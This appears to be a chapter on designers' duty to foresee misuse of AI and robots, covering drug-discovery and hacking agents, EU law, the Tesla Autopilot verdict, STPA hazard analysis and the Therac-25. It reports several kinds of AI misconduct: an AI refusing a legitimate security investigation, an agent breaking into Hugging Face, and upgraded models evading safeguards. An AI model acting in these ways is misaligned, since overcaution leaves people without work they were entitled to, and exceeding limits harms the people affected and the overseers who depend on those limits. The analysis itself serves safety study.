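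The IEEE, an international association of engineers, went further than Brundage and colleagues. A December 2017 draft of its ethical principles, listed by Explore AI Ethics (2017), treated how to reduce the risk of misuse as an open question. The finished version, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, made it a duty, stating that creators "shall guard against all potential misuses". Nobody could meet this standard if it is taken literally, since it includes misuses that no one can foresee or prevent. The recommendation under the principle is more realistic, asking creators to know the methods of misuse and to design systems that leave as few opportunities for it as possible. The IEEE also wants the public to learn about the dangers, for example through workshops run by police officers, which would give part of the work to people other than designers.

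### Objections about who is to blame

Some people reply that tools are neutral. Bassil ends his essay on the MegaSyn test with a version of this view: "AI can offer new poisons, but we decide how to use them." He adds that even a chemical weapon can have a good use, since doctors learned from mustard gas how to treat some blood cancers.

The duty to plan for misuse belongs to the people who design things, so it applies even when the thing itself, such as a molecule, has no intentions. The makers of a delivery drone decide how much it can carry, whether it can recognise faces and who can buy it, and each of these choices makes some uses easier than others. Floridi made a similar point in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (2013), which described "moral enablers" that are neutral in themselves but make good or bad behaviour much easier. The medical value of mustard gas is a good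 reason not to ban research on dangerous chemicals, but the chemicals still need to be locked away.

A related objection is that, although designers make choices, the wrongdoer's free choice breaks the link between the designers' work and the harm. On this view, the person who knowingly commits a fraud is responsible for it, not whoever built the software.

A person who deliberately misuses a robot or AI agent deserves most of the blame, but the designer still has a duty to take precautions. A landlord who leaves the master keys in an unlocked lobby is careless, because locks exist to keep out dishonest people, but it would be unfair to treat him as a burglar. Likewise, a designer who fails to guard against misuse can usually be accused only of carelessness. How much a careless designer should pay is a separate matter for courts and lawmakers.

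### Objections about what precautions can achieve

Precautions can also hurt honest users. After the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, Hugging Face wanted to investigate with Anthropic's Opus model. According to Happe and colleagues, the model's security safeguards made it refuse, so Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. Governments have made similar mistakes. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, put export controls on software for breaking into computers. The rules hindered researchers who routinely shared information about security flaws across borders. The United States declined to adopt them as written, and negotiators later narrowed them.

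Drawbacks like these help determine whether a precaution is reasonable, and one that does more harm than good is not. But they don't justify taking no precautions at all. Honest users will probably always lose something, though a company can reduce the loss by checking in advance who its security customers are and giving them fewer restrictions, as Happe and colleagues recommend. That would have helped Hugging Face only if it had registered before the break-in, and it gives the company a great deal of power over who may defend themselves.

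A general-purpose model often lacks the context to distinguish good use from bad. A consultant testing a bank's security and a criminal robbing it may type the same request. Urbina told Scientific American that his team's search for poisons "wasn't any different" from its usual search for drugs.

If the model's words are the only evidence, this objection holds for many requests. But the developer usually has other evidence. It may know who holds the account and whether the target's owner has agreed to a test, and it can look for patterns across thousands of requests. A few kinds of help, such as designing a chemical weapon, could do so much harm that it makes sense to refuse nearly everyone. Many requests fall in between, and a developer will sometimes judge them wrongly whether it leans toward helping or refusing.

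Donald Christiansen, a former editor of the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, argued in IEEE-USA InSight that once a product is widely available, its developers can no longer control its uses, and limiting misuse falls to the public and its representatives. He thought engineers were better at inventing countermeasures than at predicting misuse.

Christiansen is right about the position after release. Before release, however, the developer still controls the most important decision, which calls for more care because nobody can undo it. Brundage and colleagues listed several alternatives to publishing everything, including assessing a result's risks before publication, sharing it only with trusted organisations, and letting people use a model through a service without receiving a copy. They also warned against citing misuse to justify secrecy when a company's real aim is to protect itself from competitors,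 and proposed that anyone who holds back research state the reasons publicly.

Finally, discussing misuse may give people ideas for it. Christiansen reports that engineers are reluctant to publicise harmful uses of their products, and that a few extreme sceptics fear that the public would find more ways to do harm if it had more technical knowledge. The worry is reasonable when a discussion includes working instructions. A general warning reveals much less, and criminals already have a stronger motive than designers to think of such uses. Without such discussion, drug designers would have remained as unaware of potential misuse as Urbina's team was before it received its invitation.

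Security researchers have argued for decades about how to disclose flaws. Some publish them openly to force companies to fix them, while others tell the company privately and wait for the repair. Happe and colleagues explain why private disclosure doesn't work for an AI agent that can look for flaws anywhere. A researcher who finds one flaw can warn the company responsible, but someone who builds an agent that finds flaws would have to warn everybody. The builder can still explain in general terms what such agents can do, and give defenders time to use one before the public gets it.

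### What designers can foresee and prevent

Even if designers owe precautions, their share of responsibility still has to be settled when many people contribute to a harm. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, considers cases in which many people's individually harmless actions together produce something bad. He proposes a deliberately strict default: everyone who helped cause the outcome should be fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. People can escape this responsibility, for example by showing that they were not involved. He aims to prevent such outcomes, reasoning that people who know in advance that they will have to answer for the result will be more careful and will restrain one another.

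Two Dutch court cases show when the default should not apply. The law allowed two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held all three riders in a row fully responsible, including the two who had been riding legally until the third joined them, because any of them could easily have corrected the situation. Boats on the river Merwede could moor three abreast. When a fourth tied up alongside in 1931, the court held only the fourth responsible, since the other three could not easily move. Floridi suggests that in the many cases in between, responsibility could vary with each person's ability to avoid the outcome.

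Floridi's theory needs some adjustment for deliberate misuse, because a fraudster's part in a fraud is not harmless. He allows for this by still holding people individually responsible when their own conduct is already wrong. Calling a designer "fully" responsible for a crime that someone else planned is also questionable, and Floridi accepts that his rule can be unfair and could discourage innovation. His comparison between cyclists and boats is still useful. A company that hosts a model is like one of the cyclists, since it can close a fraudster's account today, while a researcher who published a model three years ago is more like the owner of a boat with others moored on either side.

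Agreeing that many people share responsibility doesn't settle how to divide it. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* illustrates this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and had to shut down after conversations with users led it to post racist and misogynistic messages. One analysis placed the blame mainly on the designers, the developers and those who decided to release it. It is hard to see why the users should be so much less responsible, since some of them had set out to corrupt the chatbot. By the argument for precautions, both groups did wrong, the users by corrupting Tay and Microsoft by exposing a program that learned from strangers to people who could be expected to test it.

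Happe and colleagues use a thought experiment to find the limit of a tool-maker's responsibility. Someone builds an agent for testing computer security that runs on another company's language model, and gives it the best available safeguards against attacking the wrong systems. Later, the user replaces the model with a more capable one, or its provider upgrades it, and the new model gets past the safeguards. If nobody could reasonably have anticipated this when the tool was built, Happe and colleagues argue, blaming the tool-maker means retroactively imposing a duty the tool-maker could not have met. The tool-maker still contributed to the harm, and may still have duties as the maker, but deserves less blame.

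The conclusion follows, but few tool-makers can now claim the same excuse. Happe and colleagues report that one hacking agent became 16 to 25 times more successful when it ran on newer models. After such an improvement, tool-makers may be unable to predict how a new model will escape, but they should expect that users will install one and that the old safeguards may fail. Tool-makers could block the agent from running on models they have not tested. Happe and colleagues also recommend that they name the model versions they have tested and list publicly the actions their safeguards cannot prevent. A determined user can still edit the code to remove these protections, and the maker can then do little to prevent harm.

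The user also shares responsibility. According to Happe and colleagues, someone who sets an agent to work is responsible, as an employer is, for what the agent can be expected to do, unless the tool or model contains hidden malicious instructions.

### From a kitchen knife to an open-weight model

The same conditions lead to very different duties for different products.

| Product | Power it adds | What the maker can foresee | What the maker can do |
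|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife | Almost none, since knives are everywhere | A few buyers will stab someone | Very little without ruining the knife |
| Drug-discovery model | Possibly a great deal, but only to people who can make what it designs | A user may search for poisons | Choose its customers, limit access and watch for alarming searches |
| Security-testing agent | A great deal, especially to novices | Criminals will want to use it | Check permission to test, keep records and test new models |
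| Open-weight model | Depends on its abilities and on what others have published | Broad kinds of misuse | A great deal before release and almost nothing afterwards |

The maker of a kitchen knife can be nearly certain that somebody will use one to attack a person, but foreseeing this creates hardly any duty to prevent it. The attacker could use another knife, and a blade too dull to hurt anyone would also be too dull to cut meat. Shops can easily refuse to sell knives to children, which probably does some good. It would be unreasonable to expect the maker to question each cook.

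The designers of a drug-discovery model have a much greater duty to plan for misuse. The harm could be enormous, the MegaSyn test has made it foreseeable to everyone in the field, and a company that sells to a limited number of laboratories can find out who they are. Critics are right that a user would need other skills and materials to turn a design into a weapon. That lowers the risk, and it also means that precautions at other stages, such as checks by companies that make chemicals to order, may prevent more harm than anything the software's designers could add.

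The case for usefulness is strongest for security-testing agents. After Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it identified 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month the year before. Withholding such tools from everyone would leave those flaws open to attackers who have their own tools. The maker therefore has a duty to find out whether the operator has the target owner's permission. Asking a human to approve each step is not enough. As Happe and colleagues observe, this can stop an honest operator from causing an accident, but a criminal will approve the attack. One reason to write a threat model is to establish which of these people the designers are planning for.

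The developer of an open-weight model has to meet nearly all of this duty before release. Once people have downloaded the files, the developer cannot watch how they use them or close their accounts, and users can remove the built-in refusals. Developers should therefore judge the model by what it can do without those refusals. Happe and colleagues generally favour open weights, because they let outsiders inspect a model and prevent a few companies from deciding who may use it. They make an exception for models with offensive hacking abilities, which they would offer only through a controlled service that verifies its customers. Powerful models used to need hardware that was too expensive for many people to have at home, but small models have started to produce competitive results in hacking tasks.

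As with the knife, a developer's duty is weaker when an equally capable model is already available and publishing another adds little power to do harm. But this has to be true for the particular harm and the people who might cause it. If only experts can get the existing model to work, its availability does not excuse releasing one that anybody can use, and the first developer to publish a dangerous ability cannot use this excuse at all.

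## Describing intended use and foreseeable misuse

A design team starts by writing down what the machine is for, because misuse can only be judged against a stated purpose. The description also covers the machine's users, the bystanders near it, the conditions it will work in, and what people will predictably do wrong with it. Engineers later use this document to decide which situations to check for hazards, so they will probably overlook anything it leaves out.

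Bystanders are the easiest people to forget, because they don't buy the robot or see its manual. Teams also describe operating conditions too vaguely. A shop assistant deciding whether to send a robot out on a frosty morning needs a condition like "no ice on the route" rather than "suitable weather".

For an AI agent, the operating conditions are mostly the accounts, tools and websites it can reach. The description of an agent that books business travel might specify the company card and a spending limit. The agent's bystanders would include the hotel clerks who receive its emails. The team should also predict that busy employees will approve its bookings without reading them.

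### Definitions in standards and European law

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" comes from product safety, not AI, and its meaning varies between the documents that use it. One is ISO 12100, the international standard for assessing the risks of machinery. Another is ISO 21448, which covers driving functions that are unsafe without being faulty, as when a working camera fails to pick out a pale lorry against a bright sky. The European Union's AI Act and 2023 Machinery Regulation also use the phrase.

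| Document | What counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse | Does it reach malicious acts? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 (2010 edition) | Use the designer did not intend, but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour | Not in practice, since its examples are lapses and shortcuts |
| ISO 21448 | Use the manufacturer did not intend, including use that results from trusting the system too much | No |
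| EU AI Act, Article 3 | Use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems | Unclear |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Nearly the same as ISO 12100 | Not through this definition, but a separate requirement does |

ISO 12100's examples of foreseeable misuse include loss of concentration, reflex reactions when something goes wrong, taking the "line of least resistance", pressure to keep a machine running, and the behaviour of children. Kenji Urada's climb over the safety fence in 1981 fits this list.

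ISO 21448 separates misuse that can itself set off dangerous behaviour, such as a driver switching on a motorway function in a town, from misuse that makes such behaviour harder to control, such as a driver not watching the road. The standard doesn't cover people who deliberately alter the system or attack it. Car makers deal with attackers under a separate cybersecurity standard.

The AI Act defines intended purpose more broadly than the two standards do. Under Article 3, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, advertisements and sales statements, so a company that promotes a use in a video can't easily call it misuse in the manual. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

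It is debatable whether foreseeable misuse under the EU AI Act includes crime. The definition in Article 3 could cover fraud, which is human behaviour and often foreseeable. But the Act's introductory text refers to "readily predictable human behaviour", much as ISO 12100 does, which suggests that the drafters had ordinary users in mind. Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter how the systems work. A designer who reads Article 9 as excluding crime would therefore still have to protect the system against hackers, but might ignore a paying customer who uses it for fraud.

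The Machinery Regulation is more explicit, requiring control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard, and manufacturers to protect safety-related software against both accidental and intentional corruption. This covers a stranger who breaks into a robot's controls, but probably not an owner who drives the robot at a neighbour, since the owner is unlikely to count as a third party.

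The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

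### Benavides v. Tesla

A fatal crash in Florida shows how much the difference between the use a manual describes and the use a product allows can matter. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S about 100 miles from his office in Boca Raton to his home in Key Largo. He had switched on Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed but needs a driver to supervise it. He was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

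The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes McGee's drive on a mostly unlit, two-lane rural road where pedestrians often walked and cars often stopped. Autopilot kept to 45 miles an hour on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. The dashboard showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

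The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no warning of them and did not brake. McGee went straight through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

In three months of owning the car, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot switched off because he had ignored warnings to pay attention. He could restore it by stopping and shifting into park and then back into drive, and he often did. He had already had one strikeout on the trip that ended in the crash. Tesla's manual warned that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, but the car let him use it on the county road.

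Benavides's family and Angulo, who had settled separately with McGee, sued Tesla. Their lawyer accepted that McGee had been negligent, but argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads and shut it down when drivers showed signs of distraction. He also attacked the name "Autopilot". Condon and Fischer (2025) reported in *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case* that McGee told the jury, "I trusted the technology too much."

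In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Juries don't publish their reasons, but Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) takes the verdict as a sign that jurors accepted both criticisms of the design. The victims also had a stronger case because they weren't driving. Most people who had died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing.

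| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| All compensatory damages | About $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | About $43 million ($19.5 million to the estate, $23.1 million to Angulo) |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Total for Tesla | About $243 million |

Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is based on all the compensatory damages.

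### Tesla's side of the argument

Tesla blames the crash on a distracted driver who was speeding and, in its statement to NPR (2025), "overriding the car's system". The evidence partly supports this. McGee admitted he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. He had driven through it 30 or 40 times before without crashing. One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he could have dropped his phone and crashed in an ordinary car. Another had no study showing that drivers using Autopilot reach for things more often than other drivers do.

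The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that carmakers did not customarily restrict driver assistance by location, watch drivers with cameras or brake for hazards outside the lane. Braking for such hazards could also make a car stop for things that aren't there and be hit from behind. The brief adds that Tesla might have faced less liability if it had offered no driver assistance, which would be a poor incentive if such systems save lives.

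The objection about braking seems fair. A designer can foresee that drivers will run stop signs without having a reliable way to prevent it, and nobody should judge a 2019 car by later technology. Restricting Autopilot by location is different, because the plaintiffs' experts said Cadillac's Super Cruise already did this. One competitor's example shows that the restriction was possible, though it doesn't establish a custom. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended the restriction to Tesla and five other car makers. Tesla did not reply, and it contends that the road safety regulator later rejected the recommendation.

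Tesla's position is weakest on the strikeouts. The car already counted them and switched Autopilot off, so a longer suspension would have needed no new sensor. One of the plaintiffs' experts suggested a week's suspension after three strikeouts. That might not have saved Benavides, since McGee may have looked for his phone just as carelessly without Autopilot. But Tesla could hardly call his inattention unforeseeable when its own system had recorded it 23 times.

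Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, as pending. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court in July to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

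The punitive damages in the Benavides case look more likely to be overturned than the finding of fault. In 2025 a Florida appeal court rejected a claim for punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, partly because the system met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misusing it. In the Benavides case, however, the judge also penalised Tesla for "willful" violations after an outside expert recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

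### A use description for a delivery robot

Suppose a company plans to deliver shopping with small wheeled robots that travel on pavements. Each robot weighs 35 kg, moves at up to 6 km/h (a brisk walking pace) and makes 10 trips a day. The company will run 1,000 of them, which makes 3.65 million trips a year in total. The robot and its figures are invented for illustration.

Its description of use might begin like this:

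- Purpose: to carry groceries and hot meals from shops to homes in the same town.
- Users: shop staff who load it, customers who unlock it with a phone, technicians, and remote operators who help when it gets stuck.
- Bystanders: anyone on the pavement, including small children, wheelchair users, blind people and dogs, as well as cyclists and drivers at crossings.
- Conditions: paved footways and crossings with lowered kerbs, by day or under street lighting, in dry weather or rain. It does not operate on ice or through floodwater.

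The team then adds what people will do wrong. The first five entries below are foreseeable misuse and the last three are deliberate.

| What someone does | Why |
|---|---|
| A child climbs on for a ride | It looks like a toy |
| A shop assistant overloads it | One trip is quicker than two |
| A shop manager sends it out on ice | Orders are waiting |
| A passer-by drags it off a kerb when it gets stuck | They want to help |
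| A remote operator approves a crossing without looking properly | The last two hundred were clear |
| A thief forces the lid | To steal the shopping |
| A customer uses it to deliver drugs | To avoid being caught with them |
| An intruder takes over its controls | To drive it into traffic |

The remote operator's mistake resembles McGee's, since people have little reason to keep checking a system that usually works. Events that are rare for one robot can also happen regularly across a fleet. If a child climbs on a robot once in every 100,000 trips, a designer who watched one robot for a month might never see it, but the company should expect it about 36 times a year.

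Some behaviour is hard to place in either group. A teenager who tips the robot over for a laugh may have no wish to hurt anyone but not care whether it blocks a wheelchair user's path. Under the definition of deliberate misuse that includes indifference, the teenager belongs in the same group as the thief and the intruder. The engineers looking for accidents should also know about this case, because a robot on its side is an obstacle whatever the teenager intended.

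Companies already operate robots like this invented one. Starship Technologies, which makes pavement delivery robots, faces a lawsuit filed in 2026. The lawsuit's claims are allegations, and the invented robot is not based on them.

### Descriptions that shift the blame

A company can describe a robot's intended use so narrowly that every accident counts as misuse by someone else. If the description says the robot is for "dry, unobstructed pavements among attentive adults", a collision with a child or in the rain is misuse, even though the company knows the robot will deliver in both situations. If a tenth of trips took place in the rain, 365,000 trips a year would fall outside the intended use, which would make the company's safety analysis easier without making those trips safer.

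Comparing the description of intended use with the company's advertising, delivery records and customer complaints will usually show whether the robot regularly works in conditions that the description excludes. If it does, the team has to include and analyse those conditions or stop the robot from working in them. A limit on use is acceptable when the product enforces it. For example, a robot can enforce a "no ice" limit by checking the temperature and staying in the shop when the pavement may be icy.

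Teams can also foresee a misuse but only warn against it. The manufacturer might put a sticker on the lid telling children not to climb on, but the children most likely to do so are too young to read it, and their parents may not be watching. Safety engineers rank warnings below design changes for reasons like these. A sloping lid with nothing to hold would discourage some children, and a robot that stopped when it sensed extra weight would protect many of the others.

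Warnings are still useful for dangers that the design can't remove, provided they reach someone who can act on them. A technician, for example, needs to know which cable stays live after the power goes off. The Chamber of Commerce argues in its brief that warning people about every obvious risk teaches them to ignore all warnings. That is a good reason not to add more stickers, but it also weakens any defence that relies on existing ones. The shop assistant in a hurry will probably never read the load limit on the lid, but will notice if the overloaded robot won't move.

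## Finding accident hazards before release

A use description lists the people, places and habits that the delivery robot will encounter. Engineers then have to work out how the robot could hurt someone there. Experienced engineers will think of many dangers unaided, but these may mostly be ones they have seen cause accidents. With hazard analysis methods, they examine a design in a fixed order, so they also consider the points where nothing has gone wrong yet.

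### Checking one part at a time

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the parts of a machine, the ways each part can fail, and what each failure would do to the whole. Many teams also score every failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, multiply the scores, and start with the highest results. Part of the table for the invented delivery robot might look like this:

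| Part | How it fails | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | The pads wear out | The robot rolls on after a stop command | Test the brake every morning |
| Front camera | Mud covers the lens | The robot misses low obstacles | Detect a blurred picture and stop |
| Mobile modem | It loses the signal | The remote operator cannot see or direct the robot | Stop and wait |

The responses for the brake and the camera are sensible. Stopping when the signal drops is usually safe on a pavement, but it could kill someone if the robot is crossing a road.

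FMEA suits parts that wear out or break. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that FMEA assumes that accidents start with a failure and that a part behaves the same way alone as in the finished machine. Both assumptions are often false for software, which doesn't wear out and follows its instructions exactly even in situations its programmers never considered.

One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to shut down its descent engines when it touched the ground. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements, so it shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

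A less tragic example comes from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the rental cars parked on board, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could clear the decks. Testing the device for faults could not have revealed this problem, because the device was working as designed.

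### Losses and hazards at a road crossing

Engineers using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, start from the accident they want to prevent rather than from the system's parts. They treat safety as a control problem. People, software and organisations give commands, and an accident can happen when a command is wrong for the circumstances or is never given. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) lists confused operators, flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes STPA can help to anticipate.

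Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a road 7 metres wide, without traffic lights, and a remote operator approves each crossing by video. (All the figures for this crossing are illustrative.) The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent. Death or injury comes first, followed by damage to vehicles and a failed delivery.

Next the team names the hazards that could lead to those losses. One is "the robot is in the road without a large enough gap in the traffic". "Brake failure" would be too narrow, because it is only one possible cause and starting there may lead the team to overlook others. "The robot is in the road" would be too broad, because the robot has to enter the road to do its job. Another hazard is that the robot blocks the lowered kerb and leaves a wheelchair user stuck in the road.

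The team then restates each hazard as a safety constraint. The robot may be in the road only when the gap in traffic is large enough, and if the gap closes anyway, something must detect this and reduce the danger. The team chooses the sensor or brake later, when it knows more about what could go wrong.

A robot 0.7 metres long has to travel 7.7 metres to clear the road, which takes 4.6 seconds at 6 km/h. A car at 50 km/h covers 64 metres in that time, so the robot needs a gap of at least 64 metres. Some drivers will certainly go at 65 km/h, which raises the gap to 83 metres.

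### Who controls what

The team then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back:

- Operations managers set the remote operators' procedures and decide how many robots each operator watches. They receive delivery times and incident reports.
- A remote operator approves each crossing and receives video from the robot.
- The robot's software commands the wheels and brakes and receives camera pictures and wheel speeds.

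An arrow on this diagram means only that a command can be sent. The later steps cover what happens if nobody sends it or nobody obeys it. Drawing the diagram can itself expose a weakness. Here the managers see delivery times every day but learn of a near miss only if an operator reports it, so they could easily give each operator too many robots without noticing the effect.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

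The team looks for circumstances in which each command in the diagram would create a hazard. STPA calls these cases unsafe control actions and sorts them into four types. The table shows how the types apply to the software's command to drive forward.

| Type | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | The software does not drive the robot forward while it is standing in a traffic lane |
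| The command is given | The software drives the robot off the kerb when a car is 40 metres away |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The software drives the robot forward three seconds after the operator approved the gap |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The software stops the wheels while the back of the robot is still in the road |

The circumstances are the most important part of each entry. Whether driving forward is safe depends on where the robot is and what is approaching. The same is true of stopping, which many designers would treat as the safe choice whenever it is unclear what the robot should do.

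Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete, but the team still has to think of the circumstances. If it never considers a parked van, it will not find the accidents that parked vans cause.

### From causes to requirements

In the last step the team asks why each unsafe command might occur, and why a safe command might not be carried out.

A robot standing still in a traffic lane might have lost its mobile signal halfway across the road. The modem correctly reported the loss, the software followed its instruction to stop and wait, and the brakes held. The engineer who filled in the FMEA table was thinking about the modem, so they recorded stopping as a solution. STPA makes the danger easier to notice because it requires the team to consider when *not* driving forward would be hazardous.

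The late start is caused instead by the delay in getting the operator's approval. Suppose the video takes half a second to reach the operator, the operator takes a second to decide, and the approval takes another half-second to return. In those two seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres, so the operator needs to see 92 metres of clear road rather than the 64 needed without the delay. If a parked van blocks the view beyond 70 metres, even a careful operator cannot approve the crossing safely.

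The team can now write requirements:

| Cause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The signal drops halfway across | The robot must be able to leave the road safely without an operator |
| The operator's picture is out of date | The robot must check the gap itself immediately before setting off |
| A parked vehicle hides the traffic | The robot must use another crossing if it cannot see 90 metres of road |
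| The wheels slip on a wet kerb | The robot must detect that it is moving too slowly and retreat before it enters a traffic lane |

Designers can trace each requirement back to a cause, the unsafe command it could lead to, and the hazard and loss that could follow. A new manager who wonders a year later why the robots take a longer route to avoid a van can find the reason in this record.

New requirements can create new hazards. A robot that leaves the road without an operator might drive into a child on the far pavement, so the team has to analyse that command too. In STPA, the team also considers the worst case without estimating how often it will happen. Failures that seem too rare to analyse can still happen several times a year in a large fleet. If each of the fleet's 3.65 million yearly trips includes four crossings, and the signal drops during one crossing in a million, about 15 robots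 a year will stop in the road.

### The Therac-25

Nancy Leveson, who wrote the handbook with John Thomas, had earlier studied the Therac-25, a radiation machine that overdosed six patients between 1985 and 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) explain that the machine could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The central hazard was that the strong beam might reach a patient without the X-ray equipment in the way.

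The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these functions to software on the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection.

The software had a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and quickly pressed the return key through the other entries, and the screen showed that the beam was ready. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, but the software checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. A later correction could change the turntable's position without changing the strength of the beam.

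The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly, which she had learned to do with practice. The machine displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one prescribed, so she pressed the key to proceed and the beam came on again. Her patient should have received 180 rads (the unit of radiation dose at the time), but later simulations indicated that he had received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. In April the same thing happened to a second patient, who died within three weeks.

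The Therac-20 had the same bug. At a teaching centre in Chicago, the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class of students began making unusual corrections at the keyboard. Its hardware interlocks stopped the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an accident and works back through the events that could cause it. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and left out any that remained. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason. Such estimates can also mislead when the danger is physical. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected one dangerous malfunction in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred within two weeks in 2013.

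STPA did not exist in 1983, but a team using the same reasoning could have identified the hazard "the strong beam comes on while the turntable is in the electron position" without knowing about the race condition. The obvious requirement is a separate device that blocks the beam unless the beam's strength matches the equipment in its path.

Others came close to this answer without any new method. In September 1985 a consultant to a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, recommended an independent check on the turntable's position, and in November a Canadian regulator asked AECL for one. AECL did not install it at the time. With the check, the machine would no longer have relied on software alone, though by itself the check might not have saved the patients in Texas, where the fault seems to have been in the beam settings.

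AECL also had several chances to discover that its analysis was wrong:

| When and where | What the hospital raised | AECL's answer |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | Could the machine fire the electron beam without spreading it? | This was not possible |
| July 1985, Hamilton | A patient had burns and swelling | A switch had probably failed, though engineers could not reproduce the fault |
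| January 1986, Yakima, Washington | A patient had unexplained striped marks on her skin | The machine could not have caused them, and there had been no similar injuries |
| March 1986, Tyler | A patient felt a shock and heat | An overdose was impossible, and the hospital might have an electrical problem |

After replacing the suspect switch arrangement, AECL told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. The physicist at Yakima later gave this claim as a reason the hospital had not suspected the machine. Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist in Tyler, and the operator exposed the fault only after the second accident there, by practising her keystrokes until they could produce the malfunction at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that he had to type fast.

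Fixing that bug did not make the machine safe, and in January 1987 it overdosed another patient, in Yakima. Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 unusual because it involved coding errors. They write that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit some condition the software will encounter.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's self-driving software did not account for people who cross the road away from a marked crossing. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the seconds before the crash from the car's data.

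| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | The software reclassified her as an unknown object that would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | The software classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
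| 1.5 | 44 | The software classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43 | The software classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | An alarm sounded, and the software began a plan to slow down gently |
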